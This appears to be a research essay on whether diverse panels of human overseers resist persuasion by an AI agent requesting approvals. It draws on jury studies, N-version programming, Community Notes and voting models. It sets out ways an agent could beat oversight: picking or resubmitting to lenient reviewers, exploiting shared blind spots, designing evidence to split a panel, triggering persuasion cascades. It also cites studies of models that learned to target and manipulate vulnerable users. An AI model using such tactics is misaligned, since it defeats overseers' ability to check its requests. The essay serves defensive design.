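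In the early 1970s, social scientists began helping lawyers choose jurors using survey data rather than hunches. Before the 1972 trial of a group of antiwar activists known as the Harrisburg Seven, the sociologist Jay Schulman and his colleagues surveyed local residents to find out what kinds of people would sympathise with the defence. The jury deadlocked, with most jurors favouring acquittal on the main charge, and the method grew into a business known as scientific jury selection. But nobody knows how a jury chosen without the survey would have voted. The psychologist Michael Saks, an early critic, argued that the strength of the evidence affects verdicts far more than jurors' traits do.

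Zeisel and Diamond (1978) tested what effect the strikes had. In twelve federal criminal trials, they had the struck jurors stay in the courtroom and reach their own verdict as a shadow jury. A second shadow jury consisted of people picked at random whom neither the judge nor the lawyers had questioned. They combined the votes of real and struck jurors to estimate how each jury would have voted without strikes, and concluded that the strikes had probably changed the verdict in about three of the trials.

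So lawyers sometimes removed the people who would have resisted them, but not reliably. Defence lawyers were somewhat better at it than prosecutors, who made about as many bad strikes as good ones. Twelve trials is a small sample, and the shadow jurors knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison. Still, these were experienced lawyers with a strong reason to choose well, so a manager choosing an overseer after a short interview would probably not do much better.

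### Jurors who oppose the death penalty

Beliefs closely connected to the case can be more informative than background. In most American death-penalty cases, the same jury decides guilt and punishment, so courts exclude people who say they could never vote for execution. Lawyers call the resulting jury death-qualified. In *Due Process vs. Crime Control*, Fitzgerald and Ellsworth (1984) interviewed 717 eligible jurors in Alameda County, California, who said they could judge guilt fairly. Of these, 17.2% could never have voted for the death penalty.

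*The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) reviewed five earlier studies, all of which suggested that people who oppose the death penalty are less likely to convict. The table shows the two studies that give percentages.

| Study | Participants | Case | Guilty votes from people willing to impose death | Guilty votes from opponents |
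|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg (1970) | 200 college students | 16 short written cases | 75% | 69% |
| Jurow (1971) | 211 company employees | Recorded robbery-murder trial | 45% | 33% |
| Jurow (1971) | The same employees | Recorded rape-murder trial | 60% | 43% |

Goldberg counted anyone with "conscientious scruples" against the death penalty as an opponent, while Jurow counted only people who said they could never vote to impose it. Few of Jurow's participants said that, so the larger gaps he found are imprecise.

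Zeisel had earlier found the same tendency in real trials. He interviewed former jurors in Chicago and New York and collected 464 of their first votes. To allow for the strength of the evidence, he compared only jurors whose juries had split the same way on the first ballot, for example eight to four. Jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often than jurors with scruples in 10 of the 11 possible splits.

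Cowan and colleagues showed 288 people a two-and-a-half-hour video of a simulated murder trial. Those willing to consider the death penalty were significantly more likely to vote guilty, both before and after an hour of discussion in juries of twelve.

Jurors who oppose the death penalty are like overseers whose worldview is far from the prosecutor's, and they resist the prosecution's argument better than other jurors do. But the defence also wins them over more easily, so their resistance may come from the views they already held and have little to do with how they handle persuasion.

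It is also unclear whether they judge better. *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness* (Thompson, Cowan and colleagues, 1984) proposes two ways that attitudes to the death penalty may affect verdicts: people may interpret the evidence differently, and they may need different amounts of proof to convict. Needing more proof only makes someone less likely to convict, while interpreting the evidence differently could make them better or worse at recognising guilt.

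The experiment also offers some support for the panel claim. Nine of the juries contained only people willing to impose the death penalty, and ten included two to four opponents. Members of the mixed juries remembered the evidence better and were generally more critical of the witnesses, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's initial attitude to the death penalty. They were also less satisfied with their juries, which suggests that members' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a review panel works.

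Choosing people by belief can also change a group's racial make-up. In a survey in Solano County, California, 37% of eligible Black jurors would probably have been excluded from death-penalty juries for their beliefs, compared with 20% of white ones, according to *Fatal Flaws Revealing the Racial and Religious Gerrymandering of the Capital Jury* (2025) by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the practice. The Supreme Court has allowed it, holding that people with "shared attitudes" weren't a distinctive group in the way that Black people or women were, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Black History Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries*. An employer that screened reviewers for their beliefs might likewise screen out far more of one race or religion than another.

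### What one Black person in the jury pool changed

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. Different people turned up for jury service each day, so chance largely determined whether a defendant's jury pool included any Black people. The table shows how often juries convicted.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
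|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Chance determined the pool, so the evidence against defendants should have been about equally strong in both rows. Yet with a Black person in the pool, the conviction rate was 10 points lower for Black defendants and 7 points higher for white ones. Mixed pools removed the difference in how juries treated the two groups, rather than just making juries more lenient. We can't tell from these figures which verdicts were correct.

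The Black member of the pool often didn't serve on the jury, but she could still affect who did, because a prosecutor who used a strike on her had one fewer to use on somebody else. So part of the effect may have come from which other jurors were seated, rather than from anything she said in the jury room.

Race was clearly relevant to these trials because some white jurors may have been prejudiced against Black defendants. An approval request about a logging rule has no defendant to be prejudiced against, so this study is weak evidence that a mixed panel would help there, though it could help for other reasons.

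### Why white jurors behaved differently in mixed juries

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty, and formed 29 six-person mock juries. Fourteen were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two Black members. He used two Black members rather than one because a lone dissenter is especially likely to stay quiet or give in. The juries watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

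| Average | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| New facts raised per white juror | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Factual errors per white juror | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit of mixed groups came from white jurors, who raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat in one. Black jurors raised more points about race, but slightly fewer new facts each than the white jurors beside them. The usual explanation for the benefits of diversity, that people with different experiences contribute different information, therefore explains little here.

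White jurors in mixed juries were less likely to vote guilty than those in all-white juries, even before the discussion began. Everyone could see who was in their group from the start and gave a private verdict after the video. In all-white juries, 50.5% voted guilty, compared with 33.8% of white members and 23.3% of Black members in mixed juries. If white members of mixed juries had voted like those in all-white juries, about 41% of each mixed jury would have voted guilty on average, but the actual figure was about 30%. So the votes of the Black jurors account for roughly 9 points of the 20-point difference between the two kinds of jury, and the white jurors' lower rate of guilty votes accounts for the other 11.

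Sommers suspects that white jurors in mixed groups paid closer attention to the trial because they cared more about avoiding prejudice and expected to have to justify their views. He didn't measure either motive, and acknowledges that the jurors may have wanted the others' approval instead. If he is right, a company that collected separate votes from reviewers who didn't know about each other would lose this extra attention.

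The experiment also tested a simpler alternative to changing the jury. Before the video, half the juries answered questions about racism and the legal system, and the rest answered neutral ones. Of the people who had answered the questions about racism, 34.4% initially voted guilty, compared with 47.1% of the others. But the questions had no reliable effect on how many facts the juries discussed or how many mistakes they made. Being in a mixed group made people both more reluctant to convict and more accurate about the evidence.

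Only one of the 29 juries in this experiment reached a guilty verdict. Sixteen acquitted and twelve failed to agree. The experiment therefore can't show that all-white juries are more likely to find defendants guilty, although McMurdie and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment for that claim. It is weak evidence about juries' final decisions, though still good evidence about their discussions.

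Cowan and colleagues' mixed juries also remembered more of the evidence, although they were mixed by belief, not race. More recent research seems to support diverse juries too. A summary by SPSP, an association of social psychologists, recommends making juries as diverse as possible. However, Sommers also cites studies in which diverse groups communicated or performed worse, especially on simple tasks. Much routine approval work is simple, so a company might get more from a mixed panel by reserving it for difficult requests.

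### What happened when Arizona abolished strikes

Arizona ended peremptory strikes in January 2022, the first American state to do so. Britain had abolished them in 1988 and Canada in 2019. To estimate the strikes' effect, Halper and Kashner compared conviction rates for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants before and after the change in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live. They compared the result with New Mexico, which still allows strikes.

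After the change, the conviction rate for Hispanic defendants fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the rate for other defendants. The gap in New Mexico stayed much the same. Halper and Kashner found no change in Arizona trials that a judge decided without a jury, which makes it less likely that something else had altered how courts treated Hispanic defendants. The drop was largest under judges whose juries had convicted Hispanic defendants most often.

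The estimate holds only if any change in the strength of the cases that went to trial was the same for both groups. Halper and Kashner also had to guess defendants' ethnicity from their surnames. They had no information about the jurors, so they can't tell whether more Hispanic people served or the juries changed in some less visible way.

Some evidence suggests that race wasn't the only thing that changed. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that lawyers on each side struck people partly by race, but the two sides' strikes cancelled out and left the racial mix of juries unchanged. If strikes in Arizona's criminal trials also cancelled out by race, they must have affected verdicts by removing people with particular opinions or experiences. Racial statistics wouldn't show this, because two Hispanic jurors, for example, can differ in whether they trust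 the police.

Early figures from Maricopa County suggest instead that representation improved. McMurdie and colleagues found that more people from underrepresented minorities served on juries in 2022 than in 2019, and that the problems opponents had predicted hadn't appeared. McMurdie is a judge who had petitioned for the change, and the pandemic fell between those two years, so it is unwise to rely heavily on this comparison. The new rules also let courts call fewer people for each trial, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*.

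For *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, Fradella, Spohn and colleagues surveyed 195 people in the state's legal system. Judges mostly liked the greater efficiency, while trial lawyers regretted losing control over who sat on the jury and thought trials had become less fair. In its *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, the American Society of Trial Consultants calls the arguments for abolition unsubstantiated, though its members earn money by advising lawyers on jury selection. The lawyers may have been right that they were losing something useful to their clients, but Zeisel and Diamond's results suggest that the challenges were useful only some of the time.

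The civil trials also suggest that a simpler way to get a mixed panel is to make it larger, since larger juries included noticeably more members of minorities. If 10% of the available people belong to some group and a court picks at random, a jury of six will have no member of that group 53% of the time, compared with 28% for a jury of twelve. Likewise, a company that picks more reviewers at random is more likely to include someone with any given uncommon outlook, even one that nobody thought to ask about.

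### How a courtroom differs from an approval queue

Jurors hear a trained advocate on each side, and each advocate has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. A juror who is easy for the prosecutor to persuade still hears the defence's answer. An AI agent's reviewer often hears only from the agent, so the reviewer's susceptibility to persuasion can decide the outcome. Differences between individual overseers could therefore matter more than differences between jurors do. But the experiments with consultants and debaters showed that adding an opposing argument may help more than changing the judge.

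The two advocates also usually have similar ability, and neither is far more capable than the jury. A prosecutor can't try a thousand versions of a closing speech on simulated jurors before giving it, or remember everything a juror has said over the past year. An AI agent might be able to do both. Jury research can't show whether a sceptical temperament or an unusual background would still make a difference against such a persuader.

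Most importantly, both sides can strike jurors. If a prosecutor removes someone who would have resisted his case, the defence can remove someone who would have accepted it too readily. An approval system may lack this balance. If the agent can choose which reviewer receives a request, or can withdraw it and resubmit it when someone else is on duty, it can in effect strike as many reviewers as it likes, and no opposing side can do the same. The company could hire Dana for her scepticism, but the agent could send its logging request to her colleague instead. Assigning requests at random, and returning resubmitted ones to the reviewer who refused them, would prevent this.

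## When does a mixed panel stop a persuader, and when does it give the persuader more openings?

Even if a company assigns requests at random, one person still decides each request. The company could have several people vote instead. How much this helps depends on the decision rule and on whether the same arguments persuade all the voters. The panel claim concerns only the second factor, but the decision rule can matter more.

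### Five overseers, three decision rules

Suppose an agent puts an unsound proposal to five overseers. It has a 0.3 chance of persuading each of them, and persuading one doesn't make it more likely to persuade another.

If all five must approve, the agent has to win every one of them:

0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

If a majority decides, it has to win at least three. There are ten ways to win exactly three overseers, five ways to win four and one way to win all five:

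(10 × 0.3³ × 0.7²) + (5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7) + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.163, or 16%.

If one approval suffices, the agent fails only when all five refuse:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, or 83%.

A single overseer would approve the proposal 30% of the time. The same five people can be much safer or much less safe than one, depending on how many of them must approve it. A company with a shared queue, where any of five reviewers can approve a request, is using the least safe rule, perhaps without having chosen it.

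Requiring unanimous approval is the safest rule, but it also blocks sound proposals most often. If each of the five overseers wrongly refuses 10% of sound proposals, again independently, all five approve a sound proposal only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Unanimity therefore blocks 41% of sound proposals, while a majority vote blocks less than 1%.

If a panel reviewed 900 sound proposals and 100 unsound ones, requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority would stop 16 more unsound proposals but also block 361 more sound ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if approving an unsound proposal does more than about 22 times as much harm as refusing a sound one.

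### An argument that wins everyone

These sums assume that the overseers fail independently. Suppose instead that one unsound argument in ten wins everyone, perhaps because it exploits a gap in what all five know about the logging system. Each overseer still gives in 30% of the time overall, so each must give in to two-ninths of the other arguments (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). The agent's chance of a unanimous approval is now

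0.1 + (0.9 × 0.222⁵) = 0.1005, or about 10%.

| Decision rule | Unsound approved, independent failures | Unsound approved, one argument in ten wins everyone | Sound blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 0.24% | 10% | 41% |
| Majority | 16% | 17% | 0.9% |
| One approval suffices | 83% | 74% | 0.001% |

The shared weakness makes unanimity fail about 41 times as often but hardly affects the majority vote. Testing each overseer alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because no individual overseer has become easier to persuade. Adding overseers wouldn't solve it, since the argument would persuade a hundred as easily as five. If the agent can work out which argument persuades everyone, it will use that one every time.

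If a proposal needs unanimous approval, a panel blocks fewer sound proposals when its members make the same mistakes. Five overseers who each wrongly refuse 10% of sound proposals will together block only 10% if they refuse the same ones, but about 41% if their mistakes are independent. People with different outlooks probably have different reasons for refusing, so under this rule a mixed panel may stop more unsound proposals but also block more sound ones.

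### What mixing adds

Now suppose there are two types of overseer. Type 1 falls for argument A half the time and for argument B a tenth of the time. Type 2 does the reverse. Each type still gives in 30% of the time, averaged over the two arguments. The table shows how often a pair approves an unsound proposal when both must agree.

| Pair | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Two of type 1 | 25% | 1% |
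| Two of type 2 | 1% | 25% |
| One of each | 5% | 5% |

A persuader who picks the right argument beats a matched pair 25% of the time and the mixed pair only 5%. This is because no single argument works well on both people in the mixed pair, even though they are no more resistant than the people in a matched pair.

Mixing helps when people's weaknesses differ, but if some people are harder to persuade with every argument, the company should choose them over a mixture. Two people who each fall for either argument a tenth of the time would both give in only 1% of the time. Replacing one of them with a type 1 overseer would let argument A succeed 5% of the time. So if the single-overseer claim were true of every kind of argument, the company should choose a panel made up entirely of distant people, even if they were all alike.

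The mixed pair's advantage also depends on the agent having to use the same argument on both people. If it can write to them separately, it can send A to one and B to the other, and both give in 25% of the time. If it puts both arguments in one message, and neither weakens the other, each person gives in 55% of the time and both members of any pair give in 30% of the time. Requiring the agent to write a single case for everyone therefore protects a mixed panel only if the agent can't fit both arguments into it, or if what appeals to one member puts the other off.

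Real people's weaknesses may overlap more than this, as the small benefit of personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggests. If so, putting both Dana and her liberal colleague on the panel might add a second vote but little variety.

When one approval is enough, mixing can make a panel easier to persuade. Suppose argument A isn't available for some request, so the agent has only B. At least one member approves 19% of the time in a type 1 pair but 55% of the time in a mixed pair, because the mixed pair includes someone with a different outlook who is more easily persuaded by B.

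### Do people who work separately make different mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped that having teams work separately would be enough to make their programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which is also what the first set of sums assumed about the five overseers.

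Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. They all worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

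Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, judging by the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

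Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming attacked their experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses those critics of misdescribing it.

If the difficulty comes from the task, choosing overseers by politics or religion won't remove it. Dana and her liberal colleague may vote differently in every election and still misunderstand the same part of the logging system.

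In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that separately written programs can be expected to fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Two type 1 overseers illustrate why. If the agent picks argument A or B at random, they both give in together 13% of the time, the average of 25% for A and 1% for B. If their failures were independent, this would happen 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The rate is higher because argument A is hard for both of them to resist.

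*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends this theory to deliberate diversity, in which teams use different development methods, and shows that it makes several versions less likely to fail together. The members of the mixed pair likewise give in together only 5% of the time, below the 9% expected if their failures were independent, because the argument that works best on one works badly on the other.

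Giving a panel's reviewers different tasks may be the closest equivalent to having them use different methods. One reviewer could trace everything that depends on the logging rule while another reruns the agent's tests. This would probably keep them from making the same mistakes more reliably than political differences would.

Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that these theories predict the average result for randomly chosen pairs of versions, not the result for a specific pair. A company has specific reviewers, so it would need to give them the same unsound proposals and count how many they both accept.

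In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the agents Knight and Leveson's specification and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests; if the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

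Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Voting dealt well with one bad member, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times because at least two of their members were wrong on the same tests.

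Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. These results are consistent with the finding that AI judges make overlapping errors.

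The groups written by a single model were nevertheless slightly more reliable than the mixed groups, with an average score of 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because the stronger models contributed more of the single-model groups. If so, the quality of a panel's members matters more than their variety here too.

### Evidence designed to split a panel

A persuader that decides which tests to run can sometimes exploit differences among a panel's members, even if it reports every result truthfully. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model of a prosecutor persuading a single judge to a group that votes. Its simplest example translates easily to a software company.

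Suppose reviewers from security, operations and customer support vote on a change that will help one of their teams and burden the other two. The team it helps will gain 1.1, and the others will lose 1 each. Each team is equally likely to gain, so without evidence every reviewer expects an average of (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3 and votes against the change. If a test revealed which team would gain, the reviewers from the other two would still vote against it.

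But the agent can design a test that identifies only one of the teams that won't gain. If the test rules out customer support, then security and operations each have an even chance of gaining. Each expects to gain (1.1 − 1) / 2 = 0.05 on average, so both approve. Whichever team the test rules out, the other two form a majority, so the change always passes. Each team loses 0.3 on average.

Three reviewers from the security team would be harder to exploit. The agent could get the change approved in the third of cases where security gains. It could also get some bad cases approved by making them look the same as the good ones, until the reviewers expected only to break even. Each good case can offset 1.1 bad ones, so the change would pass 70% of the time (0.333 + 0.333 × 1.1).

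| Panel | Majority vote | All must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers with the same interests | 70% | 70% |
| Three reviewers with opposed interests | 100% | 0% |

The mixed panel is easier to persuade than the uniform one when a majority decides, but impossible to persuade when the vote must be unanimous. The three results always add up to −0.9, so no evidence can make all three reviewers expect a gain.

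Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that under unanimity, the persuader's evidence never leaves any voter worse off on average than no evidence would. Under a simple majority, it never makes most voters better off and may make them worse off, even if all the voters would make the same decision once they knew the facts. If such voters also rank the possible situations from best to worst in the same order, they all prefer unanimity, because it forces the persuader to provide more informative evidence.

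The voters could instead keep the majority rule and promise to refuse any proposal without a fully informative test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that the voters would keep this promise, since a majority would be tempted to approve after an incomplete but encouraging test. A company could make the promise for its reviewers by specifying the tests itself, which would also stop the agent from choosing what to reveal.

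*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) finds, in a related model of large elections, that a persuader can achieve any result by adding information, even when voters have information of their own. But voters could also rationally respond in other ways, and the finding may not apply to a panel of five.

### Winning members in turn

The agent may not have to persuade everyone at once. Suppose it can try three arguments on each of the five overseers, and each argument has an independent 0.3 chance of working. It then persuades any given overseer 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and all five 12% of the time, about fifty times the original 0.24%. The company can prevent most of this increase by cancelling earlier approvals whenever the agent revises its case. The agent must then persuade all five with the same version, and it has only a 0.7% chance of doing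 so in three tries.

One approval can also help the agent win the next. Caillaud and Tirole call this a "persuasion cascade" in *Consensus building* (2007). In their model, a sponsor needs a committee's approval for a project that may help or harm each member. A member can make the effort to find out how the project affects her, or vote without investigating. The sponsor decides which members get a detailed report on the project.

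Suppose a panel member has a 40% chance of gaining 1 from a project and a 60% chance of losing 1. Without more information, she refuses it. Investigating reduces her payoff by 0.1. If she were the only reviewer, she would always investigate, and she would approve the project 40% of the time. Now suppose the project also needs approval from a second reviewer with the same prospects.

| Reviewers | Who investigates | Project approved |
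|---|---|---|
| One | She does | 40% |
| Two with unrelated interests | Both | 16% |
| Two with similar interests | One, and the other follows her | 40% |
| Two with similar interests, kept uncertain | One or neither | 57% |

In the third row, the second reviewer's chance of gaining rises from 40% to 70% when she learns that the first will gain. That is enough for her to approve without investigating, so her veto adds no protection. In the last row, the sponsor secretly asks one reviewer to investigate for 71% of projects and neither for the other 29%. A reviewer who gets no report thinks it likely enough that her colleague has checked, so she approves. Adding the second veto therefore makes approval more likely than it was with one reviewer.

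The best theoretical argument for mixing a panel when everyone must agree comes from Caillaud and Tirole. They find that, for a given level of initial support, the sponsor of a proposal does better the more closely the members' interests match. When two members' interests conflict, one member's approval is evidence that the proposal is bad for the other, so the sponsor can't use that approval to win the other over.

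They also find that a member who already strongly supports the proposal is of little use to the sponsor. She would approve it without investigating, so the others learn nothing from her approval. The sponsor should start with the most favourable member whose approval will still sway enough of the others. If Dana is on the panel, that could well be her. If her colleagues assume that anything she accepts must be safe, persuading her wins their votes too, and her scepticism makes the panel easier to persuade.

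In this model nobody can fool a reviewer who investigates, so the only danger is that too few reviewers investigate. An agent that could also mislead those who do would gain more from a cascade.

### Finding the susceptible member

Some of the five overseers may be easier to persuade than others. Suppose four of them each give in 15% of the time and the fifth gives in 90% of the time, which keeps the average at 30%. The agent's chance of success then falls from 0.24% to 0.05% if approval must be unanimous, and from 16% to 10% if a majority is enough. If one approval is enough, the chance rises from 83% to 95%, and an agent that knows who the fifth overseer is has a 90% chance by approaching only that person.

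Models can learn to recognise such people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers, a model learned to identify those users from background details and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

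A company that tested its agent on typical reviewers could likewise miss how it treats an unusual one. But the experiment had no real users, and the researchers designed the weakness the model found. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current methods of training on human feedback may also reward manipulation.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that models targeted customers without special training. They secretly instructed 15 models, acting as customer assistants, to promote an option the models wouldn't otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so, and twelve used customers' distress or money problems to support the recommendation.

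Among the nine models that anyone can download, the instruction increased this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But the models put slightly less pressure on customers who admitted knowing little than on those who claimed to know a lot, so they didn't target every apparent weakness. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the hidden option in no more than 2.1% of its replies.

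The researchers measured what the models wrote, not whether it would have persuaded anyone, and the hidden goal came from the business running the assistant. Still, the result suggests that a model with a reason to persuade a reviewer may use whatever she tells it about her deadlines or worries.

A monitor might not notice this pressure. Classifiers trained to distinguish it from ordinary salesmanship were 79% accurate, while general-purpose models averaged at most 62%. The trained classifiers did worse on weaknesses that weren't in their training data.

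Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder for a model to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can only learn what works on average. This protection disappears if the raters talk to the model. A company could therefore choose a panel at random, hide its members' identities and have them send questions through one shared channel. The model would then have to make one case to people it couldn't identify, which is when mixing helps most.

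### Separate votes or discussion?

Discussion can change how many overseers an agent has to persuade. Suppose all five overseers must agree, but whichever side has a majority at the start always persuades the others. The agent now needs to win over only three people, and its chance rises from 0.24% to 16%. Suppose instead that a majority decides, but anyone who sees through the argument can explain the flaw to everyone else. The agent now has to fool all five, and its chance falls from 16% to 0.24%. Real discussions will fall between these extremes, depending on whether people respond more to reasons or to being outnumbered.

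Caillaud and Tirole's model gives one reason to let members talk. Unless two reviewers compare notes, the sponsor can keep each unsure whether the other has investigated. Once each learns that the other hasn't investigated either, both refuse, and the sponsor's chance of approval drops from 57% back to 40%.

Discussion doesn't stop the simpler cascade, in which one member investigates and the other knowingly follows her. But that result assumes that investigating reveals the truth. Caillaud and Tirole acknowledge that if an investigation gave only an imperfect answer, the member who had investigated might pass the report to her colleague to double-check, so communication between members could matter. Reviewers of AI agents also get imperfect answers, since a change can pass every test they run and still be unsafe.

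Some of the advantage of mixed juries may have come from jurors expecting to justify their views to one another, which is another reason for panel members to discuss their views.

A company could get some of the benefits of both by having each reviewer record a vote and her reasons before she sees anyone else's. The reviewers could then discuss the request without the agent present, and anyone who switched from refusing to approving would have to name the fact that changed her mind. If her only reason was that a colleague had approved, her new vote would add no evidence beyond his.

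## How have panels built on disagreement worked in practice?

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, is probably the largest panel that depends on agreement between opponents. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The system started in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta and TikTok have since adopted versions of it. X publishes the ratings and the algorithm, so researchers can study this panel in far more detail than a jury.

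### How the algorithm finds agreement between opponents

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

Here μ is the general level of all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. Both lie on one scale with zero in the middle, so the term is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n isn't extreme and the note passes some further checks.

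Suppose the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for left-wing raters and +1 for right-wing ones. Note A has 100 raters, and the 80 who are left-wing love it. Both sides moderately like note B.

| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Overall average | Quality, i_n | Viewpoint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.35 | +0.45 for the left, −0.45 for the right |
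| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Note A's quality is the midpoint between the two sides' averages minus the general level, or (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.35. The viewpoint term accounts for the difference between the sides. Note A therefore stays hidden and note B can appear, even though note A has the higher overall average, and another thousand favorable ratings from the left wouldn't change that.

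The algorithm also lowers the quality score of notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the effect is as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero quality. Note B would need 36 ratings before its score reached 0.40.

X doesn't need to know anyone's party for this, because its algorithm can identify people with different viewpoints from their votes alone, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. A company could do the same with its reviewers' past decisions, and would learn more about who disagrees with whom than it would from their party or religion. But X uses only one scale of viewpoints, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out. Two raters who clash over politics therefore count as opponents on every subject, including those where they would make the same mistake.

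### What the panel gets right and what it misses

Community Notes seem to be accurate and to reduce the spread of misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites one that found reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared, and another that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

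But X never publishes most notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published 8.3% of all notes by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Volunteers and AI systems wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or 10.7%.

The delay matters because posts spread fast. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a note reduces a post's reposts by about 50% if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it appears after about 48. This helps explain why research cited by Laprevotte found that introducing the system only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

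Requiring agreement always blocks some sound proposals, but many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the quality threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. He then tested a looser rule, which publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X has already published. This rule would have added 35,945 notes. When X showed notes to randomly chosen users, 85.8% of their ratings for these extra notes were favourable, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X's own rule published. The looser rule would make it harder for coordinated raters to block a note, but easier for them to get one published.

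Simulations support the idea that missing ratings cause many of the errors made by X's algorithm. Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on invented notes and raters whose true qualities they knew. When every rater judged every note, it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% under every set of conditions, even though all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of those it published didn't deserve publication. A small minority of raters acting in bad faith could make the results much worse.

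### Raters who learn what the panel will decide

In September 2022, X began to judge raters by how often they agreed with the final verdict on a note. New contributors had to build a record of agreement before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority camp moved towards the majority after this change. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained held less extreme positions on average.

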